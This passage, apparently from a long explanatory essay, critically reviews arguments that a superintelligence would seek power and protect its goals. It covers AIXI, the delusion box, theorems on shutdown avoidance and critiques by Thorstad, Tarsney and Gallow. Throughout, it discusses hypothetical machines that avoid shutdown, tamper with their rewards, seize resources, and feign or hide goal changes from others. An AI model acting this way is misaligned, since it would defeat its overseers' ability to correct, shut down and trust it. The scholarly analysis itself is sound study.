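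If a rival does better in some environment than a robot that only twitches, it must at some point act differently from the robot. We can define a second environment that is identical up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent twitches and 0 forever if it does anything else. This environment is computable, and the rival does worse in it than the robot. The same construction works for any policy, so any rival that does better in one environment does worse in another. Similarly, every agent maximises some utility function if utility functions are unrestricted.

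Some agents that behave differently from AIXI do better by other standards. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an agent called AIQI that has no model of the world. It predicts how much reward each action will eventually lead to, usually picks the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. If its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards, it eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best reward still available. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this in every computable environment when the margin is small.

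But judging an agent only by what is "still available" weakens the standard considerably. Leike and Hutter had pointed out that an agent can meet a weaker standard of this kind by walking into a trap, where doing as well as possible is easy because no action brings much reward. An agent that keeps experimenting may also take actions that it knows are probably dangerous. It isn't obvious that a superintelligence would behave more like AIQI than like AIXI, and calling it "ideal" doesn't settle which it would resemble.

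### Rewards and the delusion box

AIXI's behaviour also depends on its rewards, which the definition leaves to the designer. Hutter imagined giving a humanoid robot an AIXI brain and rewarding it for a charged battery, a body in good condition and its teachers' approval. He thought it might manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. He also thought it would probably kill itself if its teachers had raised it to believe that death led to the maximum reward forever, but probably not if they had raised it to expect the minimum reward.

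AIXI's behaviour depends on where zero lies on its reward scale, which makes no difference to an ordinary expected utility maximiser. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. Death brings no further reward, which counts as 0. When all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death, but subtracting 1 from each of them makes death at least as good as any other outcome.

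*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses the reward scale to make an agent cautious. The agent can receive a very low reward, −L, and considers all conceivable environments. It can never rule out that something new will lead to −L from then on, so it has a reason to avoid novelty and hand control to a mentor.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) contains the best-known derivation about rewards. It describes a hypothetical "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. If the reward is part of what the agent observes, the agent can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

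Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from the world if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even on the generous assumption that the agent would get the maximum reward if there were no box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when:

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure.

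Ring and Orseau applied the same reasoning to agents with other aims. An agent that wants to reach a goal will use the box if it recognises success only by what it observes. So will an agent that wants to predict its observations, because the box can make them perfectly predictable. But an agent that wants knowledge will not consistently use the box, because it learns nothing about the rest of the world from observations it has invented. All these agents maximise expected utility in the same way, so the difference in their behaviour comes from what they value.

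Hutter, by contrast, thought AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because it would then die and lose its long-term reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. The conclusions differ because Ring and Orseau's first agent is immortal, so it has nothing to lose by deluding itself. When Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, they argued that in a simplified case an ideal reward-seeker would still use the delusion box, but would otherwise act like an agent whose only aim was to survive. It could do both because the box can fake the reward while letting other information through.

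*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses similar reasoning to argue that machines trained with rewards might overwrite the computer memory that stores the reward. The argument also assumes that the machine wants the reward itself. Training might instead produce a machine that wants to win at chess, and such a machine would gain nothing from a false report of victory.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. He proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that is rewarded for how many diamonds it appears to have collected, so it feeds itself images of diamonds. Under Hibbard's proposal, the agent would value the diamonds in its model, which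 the images would not increase. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concedes that this works only if the model is accurate. But he thinks an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than delusion. It might, for example, mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

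## It would seek power and resources

AIXI's behaviour depends on what its designers reward, and nobody knows what the first superintelligence will value. Some people still predict that it would seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expected not only chess robots but sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to acquire resources.

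Bostrom agreed but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also explained why a machine might seek far more resources than it seems to need. Suppose its only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine will keep acquiring resources for more checks as long as acquiring them has no downside and it has nothing more useful to do.

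Bostrom expected expansion to become very easy, since a single spacecraft that could copy itself might be enough to start colonising much of the observable universe. But he accepted that expansion might not be worthwhile for a machine that lacked such technology or faced equally powerful rivals. A second goal could also stop a machine from expanding. If it is already 99.9999% sure that it has 32 good paperclips, further checks can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. Even slight concern for the people using the resources needed for those checks could outweigh that gain.

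### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would help with many different goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents are likely to seek those things. The argument that power-seeking machines will cause a catastrophe needs a stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

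Goal Realization is plausible for money, but the step to Goal Pursuit ignores costs. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take and he might well fail. Some people reply that the costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what the machine wants.

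Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires much more. Thorstad notes that most people pursue some money, far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. A machine would seek such control only if it cared very little about what happened to people, or cared so much about something else that their fate made no difference. Most mistakes in a machine's goals would be less serious. For example, a machine that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would probably be harmless.

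The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a worse mistake, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives every living person several tumours to test treatments. Thorstad replies that existing language models understand instructions better than this. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would follow the plan in Russell's example, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This suggests a superintelligence need not misunderstand the request. But the answer is weak evidence about what a machine would do with real power, because a machine could explain why people object to a plan without caring about the objection.

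Philosophers have used arguments of the same form as Bostrom's to reach much happier conclusions. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* gives several examples, including a common reading of Kant's argument that people have a reason to help one another. Whatever people want, their abilities are limited and they will sometimes need help, so they have a reason to want a world in which others are willing to give it. This works as a parody of Bostrom's argument because it also starts from what is useful for almost any goal, but it concludes in favour of helping others rather than seizing power. To answer it, a defender of Bostrom needs a relevant difference, such as that a superintelligence would not need anyone's help. That is plausible for a machine far more powerful than everyone else, but less so for a machine with equals.

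Sharadin himself objects to the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources "promotes" almost any goal. Philosophers disagree about what promoting a goal means. He considers one account based on probability and another based on fit, and argues that neither supports the premise.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced the informal argument with theorems. They used an optimal agent as a stand-in for a highly intelligent one and studied what it would do under many reward functions. Here, a reward function assigns a number to each state the agent can be in.

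Their main example has eight states. The agent begins in a starting state, which it can never return to, and has three options:

- Go left, into a room with an entrance and two further states. The agent can stay in one of these forever, but has to leave the other after each visit.
- Go right, into a room with an entrance and two further states. The agent can stay in either of them.
- Shut down, and remain in that state forever.

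Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure the power that a state s gives the agent as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can get from there. The discount rate γ makes each step count for less than the one before, by 10% if γ is 0.9. E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction turns a total into an average per step.

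Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same random reward forever, so its power is 1/2. In the right room, the agent can choose the better of two states, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. In the left room, its power is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because it can spend only half its time in the second state.

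These figures depend on the assumption about rewards. If we were certain the agent valued only shutdown, the shutdown state would give it the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore asked what happens when the same rewards move to different states. For example, a reward function might give 1 to a single state and 0 to all the others. Moving the 1 to each state in turn produces eight reward functions. Three make it best to go left, three make it best to go right, and only one makes it best to shut down. The eighth rewards only the starting state, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer any option.

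With more complicated rewards, going right can also be best for more reward functions than going left. The right room contains a copy of the left room, since the agent can do everything there that it could do in the left room, and more. So whenever a reward function makes it best to go left, swapping the rewards of the left room and its copy makes it best to go right. The reverse is not always true, so going right is best for at least as many reward functions as going left. Turner and colleagues proved that the same holds in any finite environment with this kind of symmetry, at any discount rate.

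Another of their theorems concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. If such an agent could stay forever in any of several states, it tends not to end up in any particular one. Models usually represent shutdown as one such state, so these agents tend to avoid it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened this result. In the example with two rooms, shutdown is one of four states where the agent can stay. For any set of rewards, at least three-quarters of the ways of assigning them to states make avoiding shutdown optimal. In Pac-Man, where a living player can reach thousands of other states, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

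None of these theorems is about resources. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents who care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also described an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because they measure power as an average, which a few reward functions with very large gains can raise.

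They acknowledged that even superhuman systems rarely learn to behave optimally, but expected their main conclusions to generalise. The thesis that contains this work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal agents to ones that learn.

### What "most reward functions" can predict

An agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone. Thorstad calls the move from shutdown avoidance to disempowerment "premise shifting". In the argument for catastrophe, shutdown avoidance is a reply to the objection that we could simply switch off a machine that was trying to take over, but it does not show that a machine would try to take over.

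A defender could argue that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, but disempowering humans might also close off options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. As Turner and colleagues use the word, having more power only means being in a better position to achieve one's goals. Thorstad observes that an agent might seek such power to benefit humanity or save the whales.

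He also doubts that a fact about most reward functions tells us much about the one a machine actually has. Suppose he can help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her, so helping is best in one of the two possible assignments. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 were also options, helping would be best in only 6 of the 24 possible assignments. But adding those crimes does not raise his chance of being a criminal from one half to three-quarters, because he got his values from his genes, his upbringing and his capacity to learn, none of which assigns values at random.

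A machine will get its values from its design and training. Turner and colleagues noted that some reward functions may be more likely in practice than others, which their method of counting ignores. Any argument that moves from "most reward functions" to "most machines" therefore has a serious gap. This doesn't show that training will produce good values, since that claim also needs evidence about training.

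### Dreamland

Thorstad also parodies the theorems with the Dreamland Problem, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, and the theorem that favoured the right room over the left now favours Dreamland over both.

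For example, suppose Dreamland has 93 states, which makes 100 with the starting state and the two rooms. If we put a reward of 1 on a single state and 0 on all the others, as before, we get 100 possible reward functions. Three send the agent left, three send it right, and 93 send it to Dreamland. The same reasoning that led us to expect a machine to avoid shutdown now leads us to expect it to go to Dreamland.

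Thorstad thinks this leaves a defender with two options. The first is to accept the prediction, in which case people could remove the danger by teaching machines about Dreamland. The second, better option is to say that a sophisticated machine would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, since a machine whose goal is to win at chess has no use for a choice between counting 41 sheep and counting 42. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but a defender who gives it can no longer predict what a machine will do by counting reward functions.

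In the parody, Dreamland beats the rooms because the agent can choose among Dreamland's states. Splitting one state into many by describing it in more detail would not be enough. After an ordinary shutdown, the world could continue in countless ways, and a modeller could list each of them as a separate state. But the agent could not choose among them, so shutdown would offer it no more options than before.

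The description does affect which choices lead to different states. If a modeller records only what happens outside the machine, all of Dreamland is a single state, and the theorem favours the rooms again. If the modeller records the number of sheep, the theorem favours Dreamland. The theorem is true of both models, so to decide which one fits a real machine, we have to know which differences the machine cares about. People had hoped to use the theorem without knowing that.

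The parody therefore succeeds against predictions that come from counting reward functions. It does not refute a narrower argument that doesn't rely on counting. If a machine cares about something in the outside world that it can influence only while it is running, it has a reason to keep running. This argument assumes that the machine has such a goal, which is probably true of many machines that people would want to build.

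### Four ways to have more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a version of the claim that does not assume the agent collects rewards as it moves from state to state. His agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes, and its utility function is random. He assumes that each outcome is equally likely to have any given utility, that every utility function is possible, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

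Each position the agent could be in gives it a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there. Tarsney defines four ways in which position A can give more power than position B, and proves how often a random agent would choose A:

| Kind of power | What it means | How often a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | More than half the time |
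| Interiority | B's lotteries lie entirely inside A's, so A offers more in every direction | Practically always |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once some outcomes have changed places | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once some outcomes have changed places | More than half the time |

Money or computing power would give an agent power in the sense of interiority if it increased the agent's chance of success at anything it might try. An agent prefers option A to option B if A gives it more of this kind of power, because whichever of B's lotteries it likes best, A offers the same lottery with a little probability moved from a worse outcome to a better one.

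Gallow worries that some definitions of "power" make it useful by definition, such as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and with no downside. Birthday candles with no downside are useful in the same sense, and so is an ability to dance the Macarena with no downside, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will seek either.

Tarsney answers that his results are elementary but not tautologies. His definitions, unlike the one Gallow criticises, do not refer to the agent's own ends. The results also imply that an agent will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better in the sense of interiority. And they support more specific claims about what agents will seek. Free information, for example, never takes away any of an agent's lotteries, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem, that free information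 never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off.

This is a fair answer, but it depends on the extra options being "free". A chess robot that robs a bank gains some options and loses others, such as playing chess without the police looking for it. Tarsney accepts that almost every real choice closes off some possibilities, so inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, apply exactly.

### When power doesn't predict the choice

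The permuted kinds of power apply to more choices, because they ignore which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. But permuted inclusion may predict nothing, as Tarsney shows with a choice between going up and going down. The numbers are the chances of three outcomes:

- Up: (1/2, 1/3, 1/6)
- Down: a further choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6)

Swapping the first two outcomes turns the "up" lottery into (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which is one of the two lotteries available after going down. Going down also offers another lottery, so it gives the agent more power in the sense of permuted inclusion. But the third outcome has the same chance in every lottery, so only the first two affect the decision. An agent that prefers the first outcome goes up, where it has a 1/2 chance of getting it instead of 1/3 or 1/6. An agent that prefers the second goes down and takes the 2/3 chance,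 but it would have gone down for the 1/2 chance even without the additional lottery. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it chooses the more powerful option only half the time.

Nor can anyone repair this by finding a better measure of power. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can predict which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses two positions that appeal to different kinds of agent. With ten outcomes, they work as follows. In the "veto" position, the agent rules out one outcome and the other nine each have a 1/9 chance. In the "boost" position, the agent raises the chance of one outcome to 1/4 and the other nine each have a 1/12 chance. The expected utilities are:

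| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0) | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please (values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0) | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The first agent wants protection from the one outcome it dislikes, and the second wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. To predict whether a random agent will choose the veto or the boost, we have to know how common each type of goal is, and the definition of rationality does not specify this.

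### Near absolute power

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It has an expected utility of 1 for both of these agents, and no expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position. Nobody is likely to have it, but small changes to an agent's available lotteries change their expected utility only slightly, so Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. This argument helps to bridge the instantiation gap for agents with imperfect power, but not for agents with imperfect rationality.

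Even an agent that would love to have absolute power might not try to get it. Suppose an attempt either succeeds or leaves the agent with a utility of 0. The hard-to-please agent, if it already has the boost, will gamble whenever its chance of success is above 1/4. The easy-to-please agent with the boost will gamble only if its chance is above 11/12, and with the veto it has nothing to gain. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be more informative about machines that have a good chance of nearly absolute power. We may learn little from them about machines in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals cannot control everything, and where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things they want, such as a quiet private life.

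One agent's power does not always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and refuse to give way, as people worry would happen with a superintelligence whose goals are unlike ours.

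### Random desires and biases

Gallow uses different assumptions to ask what an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, would do if her desires were chosen at random. He assumes that her desires are no more likely to favour one possible world than another, and that learning how much she values some worlds reveals nothing about how much she values the rest. A "world" includes Sia's own choices, so she may care whether she robbed a bank as well as how much money she has.

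In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. If she has n acts to choose from, her chance of choosing any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25% with three acts. This is true even if one act is to seize all available resources and another is to do nothing.

Gallow did find three biases in Sia's choices, including one towards keeping her present desires and one towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an unpredictable act is an average over many worlds, so it usually falls near the middle, whereas an act with one certain result is more likely to be the best or worst available. In one example with three acts, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or better technology would generally make the future more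 predictable.

The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes, today's is her favourite only one time in ten, so there is a 90% chance that she will wait. Gallow gives a case where this bias, which sounds like a desire to survive, makes her more likely to risk death. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with a round, so if her desires are random she will probably play.

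A bias toward an act also does not necessarily make it likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but does not make catastrophe the default result of building a superintelligence.

People who read a draft of his paper online objected to the assumption that Sia's desires about different worlds are independent. If we learned how much she valued a world with a million paperclips, we could make a good guess about how much she valued one with a million and one. Resources are useful partly because they let an agent move a long way towards the kind of world it likes, but if the values it places on similar worlds are unrelated, there is no kind of world it likes.

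Another objection was that the result about pairs of acts compares complete plans, while instrumental convergence concerns how plans begin. Suppose Sia can bring about any of 10 worlds with her present technology, and any of 990 others if she improves it first. Between any one of the 10 and any one of the 990, she is equally likely to prefer either. But there is a 99% chance that her favourite of all 1,000 is among the 990, so she will almost certainly begin by improving her technology. This agrees with the bias towards having more choices, but conflicts with the idea that random desires give no support to seeking technology. The effect would be weaker if better technology also made the results of her plans less predictable.

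These disputes are about which probabilities to assign to goals when we know nothing about them. Some of the same readers argued that the only distribution that isn't arbitrary is the one that training produces. Tarsney points out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about, though he does not claim that the goals of future machines will be anything like random. He is right if the 50% is an estimate of what a particular machine will do. A figure that comes only from treating all goals alike is a much weaker reason for worry, and information about the machine's training could greatly raise or lower it.

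## It would protect its goals

If the chess robot's owners could rewrite it to care about the law, it would stop robbing banks. Omohundro and Bostrom both expected a rational machine to resist such changes, whatever its goal was. Their argument has four steps:

1. A machine now wants X, such as wins at chess.
2. If it stops wanting X, it will do less to bring X about, so there will probably be less X.
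3. A rational machine chooses the option that it expects to lead to the most X.
4. So it will try to go on wanting X.

In a familiar example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. If he took it, he would be content with his new goal and might well achieve it. But he refuses, because when he makes the decision he doesn't want to kill anyone, and he can foresee that taking the pill would probably lead to deaths.

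Bostrom applied the argument only to final goals, since an intelligent machine will drop an instrumental goal whenever it finds a better means. For example, the chess robot might give up a favourite opening. He thought protecting final goals could matter even more to a machine than survival. Software is easy to copy, so a program might accept the loss of its current hardware if a copy with the same goals kept running elsewhere.

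### Scoring the future by present or future goals

The rule of maximising expected utility is ambiguous when an option would change the utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a program that plays chess through a text interface. The program discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move. The command replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1.

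Let u₀ be the utility function the program has now, let uₙ be the one it will have on day n, and let γ again be the discount rate. The program could score its future in two ways:

Present-goal evaluation: u₀(day 1) + γu₀(day 2) + γ²u₀(day 3) + …

Future-goal evaluation: u₁(day 1) + γu₂(day 2) + γ²u₃(day 3) + …

Suppose the program plays one game a day, scores 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and wins 60% of its games. If γ is 0.9, the weights of all future days add up to 10, so the program expects a total of 6. After typing the command it would no longer care which moves it made, and might win only 5% of its games. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which would value the command differently:

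| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to choose later moves by | Value of not typing the command | Value of typing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goal | Either goal | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present goal | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its future goal | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic program types the command. The ignorant one does not realise that the command would affect its play, so it has no preference about typing it and might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic program has a reason to protect its goal.

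Everitt and colleagues proved that this pattern holds beyond chess. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy may rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but every later action will still be optimal by its original utility function. They call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by that function, because they are defined as maximising it. The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly how each action would change it. It covers only changes to the utility function, so the program might still tamper with the chessboard software to fake its victories, much as some of Ring and Orseau's agents would use a delusion box.

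The hedonistic agent is the basis for a parody of the original argument. If step 3 were "a rational machine chooses the option that it expects to give it the most utility", it would follow that a rational machine swaps its goal for one that is always satisfied. A defender can answer that "the most utility" should mean the most as measured by the machine's present goal. This is a natural reading, but the axioms of expected utility theory do not require it. They apply to an agent's preferences at a single time, and an agent could consistently prefer a high future score to everything else.

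Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, hold that a machine that tampers with its own record of success has not changed its final goal. In their view, it wanted high scores all along, and its designers were wrong about what it wanted. That may be the best description of some machines. But if we say that every chess machine that stops playing never wanted to win, the claim that agents protect their goals becomes trivially true, and designers can no longer use it to predict whether their machine will keep playing.

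### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons.

In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. She took the means to her goal on the first day, and when she did nothing on the second, she no longer had the goal. So she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time. They call this the timing problem.

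Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a prediction that would hold even for a machine with a pointless goal, such as counting grains of sand. Ends-rationality, which requires a machine to choose its ends for good reasons, doesn't give them that prediction, because such a machine might examine the goal and drop it. The example of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill is also less persuasive, because he has reasons to refuse that a sand-counting machine may lack. He believes that killing is wrong, and the pill might make his life worse.

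The "wide-scope" interpretation of instrumental rationality supports Southan and colleagues. On this view, rationality requires only that an agent's ends, means and beliefs fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to restore the fit when someone has an end but does not intend the means: intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means are necessary. Marian dropped the end when she lost interest in the wall. But critics of the wide-scope view doubt that all three are equally rational. For example, Marian could also have restored the fit by persuading herself that the wall would get painted without any work.

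Most readers who discussed the paper online thought that Marian does make a mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants a blue wall and knows her decision will prevent one. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure you will lack the means to your goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because you then never fail at a goal you still have. One reader answered that means-irrationality lies in failing to take the necessary means, and that the failure to achieve the goal can come later. This seems right. If Marian had thrown away her paint on the first day, she would have been irrational that day, even though she had not yet failed to paint the wall.

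Whether the goal itself deserves an exception depends on the kind of goal. Southan discussed a woman called Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. A reader counted this as a failure, since Ronya had wanted to minimise the number of times she was offered cake and did not eat it. Southan disagreed, because eating cake was no longer her goal by Tuesday.

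Each count is correct for some goals. Someone who plans to have curry on Friday usually wants it only if she still feels like curry then, and loses nothing if her tastes change. A parent who wants a child to be safe next year wants this even if the parent will have stopped caring by then. A paperclip maximiser, as people usually describe it, is like the parent, because a missing paperclip lowers its utility whether or not it will still want paperclips.

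Even a goal like Ronya's can give an agent a reason to keep it. If she scores a point for each slice she eats while wanting cake, keeping the goal gives her one point on Tuesday and dropping it gives her none. Southan said that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything, and that the point was only that it leaves nothing unsatisfied. Leaving nothing unsatisfied is enough to avoid means-irrationality in the paper's sense, but an expected utility maximiser has to choose the option with the higher total.

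Other readers thought that the argument applied only to short-sighted agents. Suppose that two actions would each produce ten paperclips at the next step, but one would also make the agent want cakes instead. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no preference between them. An agent that counts all the paperclips it will ever make avoids the second action, because it would make no more paperclips afterwards. Southan replied that this did not matter, because the paper was about what rationality forbids, not what any agent would do. Southan also accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational.

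The timing problem is therefore a good objection to the claim that every means-rational agent must protect its goals, but it is weak when the agent plans ahead and cares about the future unconditionally. One reader doubted whether anything less should count as having a goal, since a goal that an agent doesn't mind losing hardly seems to be a goal. Southan answered that a goal is anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and that we should not assume a superintelligence will care about its goals as humans do. That caution is reasonable, but it means we have to find out how a machine cares about its goal before we can predict whether it will protect that goal.

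### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives a very strong version of the argument, in which an agent interested only in maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it can predict would alter that function.

An ideally rational agent would sometimes let its goals change. Gallow describes a case in which his imaginary superintelligence, Sia, wants only to push the button on her left as often as possible. Pushing it will make her want only to push the button on her right, and pushing that one will make her want to push the left one again. Protecting her goal would mean never pushing the left button, so her best plan is to push it and let her goal change.

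More realistic exceptions involve other agents. Miller and colleagues think most such cases meet three conditions: the machine expects the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe what it wants.

Promises can meet these conditions. Suppose Alice's help is worth 10 paperclips to a machine, which promises her 3 paperclips in return. Once she has helped, the machine will do better by keeping the 3 paperclips. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't help, and the machine gets nothing. If it visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise is worse than losing 3 paperclips, she helps, and it ends up with 7. A good reputation can sometimes make a promise credible too. But a machine that can rewrite itself can always become honest later, so it has less to lose from a bad reputation, and others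 therefore have less reason to trust its reputation.

A machine might also change its goals to make a threat believable or to avoid punishment. Omohundro noted that a machine could deter attackers by visibly coming to value revenge, and that a criminal machine might agree to value obeying the law to stay out of prison. In bargaining, a machine that would hate to receive less than $80 of a shared $100 will probably get $80. If both sides have made themselves hate receiving less than $80, neither gets anything. Miller and colleagues also imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies, and so makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of increasing the total number of paperclips.

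The theorem about realistic agents does not rule out any of these changes. Everitt and colleagues assume that the world responds to what an agent does but not to changes in its utility function. In their model, Alice could not react to the machine's new dislike of breaking promises.

An agent that changes its goal can end up working against its original one. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce 500 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the allies' shared goal, war is worth (½ × 100) + (½ × 100) = 100 and giving in is worth ½ × 500 = 250, so they give in. The paperclip maximiser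 now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it approved of each change when it made it. It could have avoided this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept a later one that was bad by its original goal.

A machine would often do better still by only pretending to change, or by hiding a program that would later restore its old goal. Other agents would therefore demand good evidence that the change was real. The changed machine would also have a reason to search itself for such a program, since it would want to protect its new goal.

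Miller and colleagues expect a machine far more powerful than everyone else to keep its original goal, because it gains little by winning anyone's trust. If the machine has many equals and can barely survive among them, they expect it to give up almost everything it originally valued in order to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy. This second prediction also assumes an agent that judges every change by its present goal, so that assumption doesn't establish that any rational machine will keep its goals whatever its circumstances.

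An agent may have reason to change its goals even when no other agents are involved. A machine might want one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has proved the conjecture, it can save memory by deleting the part of its utility function that applied only if the conjecture was false. Bostrom added that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate.

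### Random desires

Gallow asked whether Sia would tend to keep her desires if they were chosen at random. In his example, she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, A and B, or change them, in which case she will prefer A and take it.

If Sia cares only about which prize she gets, she never has a reason to change her desires. Half the time she already prefers A, and changing them makes no difference. The other half of the time she prefers B, and she has to keep her desires to get it.

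She may also care about whether her desires change, which gives three possible results: keeping her desires and taking A, keeping them and taking B, or changing them and taking A. If her feelings about each result are independent and equally variable, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she has a 2/3 chance of keeping her desires. With ten prizes instead of two, the chance would be 10/11 (about 91%). The bias arises because keeping her desires lets her present preferences decide her later choice, while changing them allows only one result.

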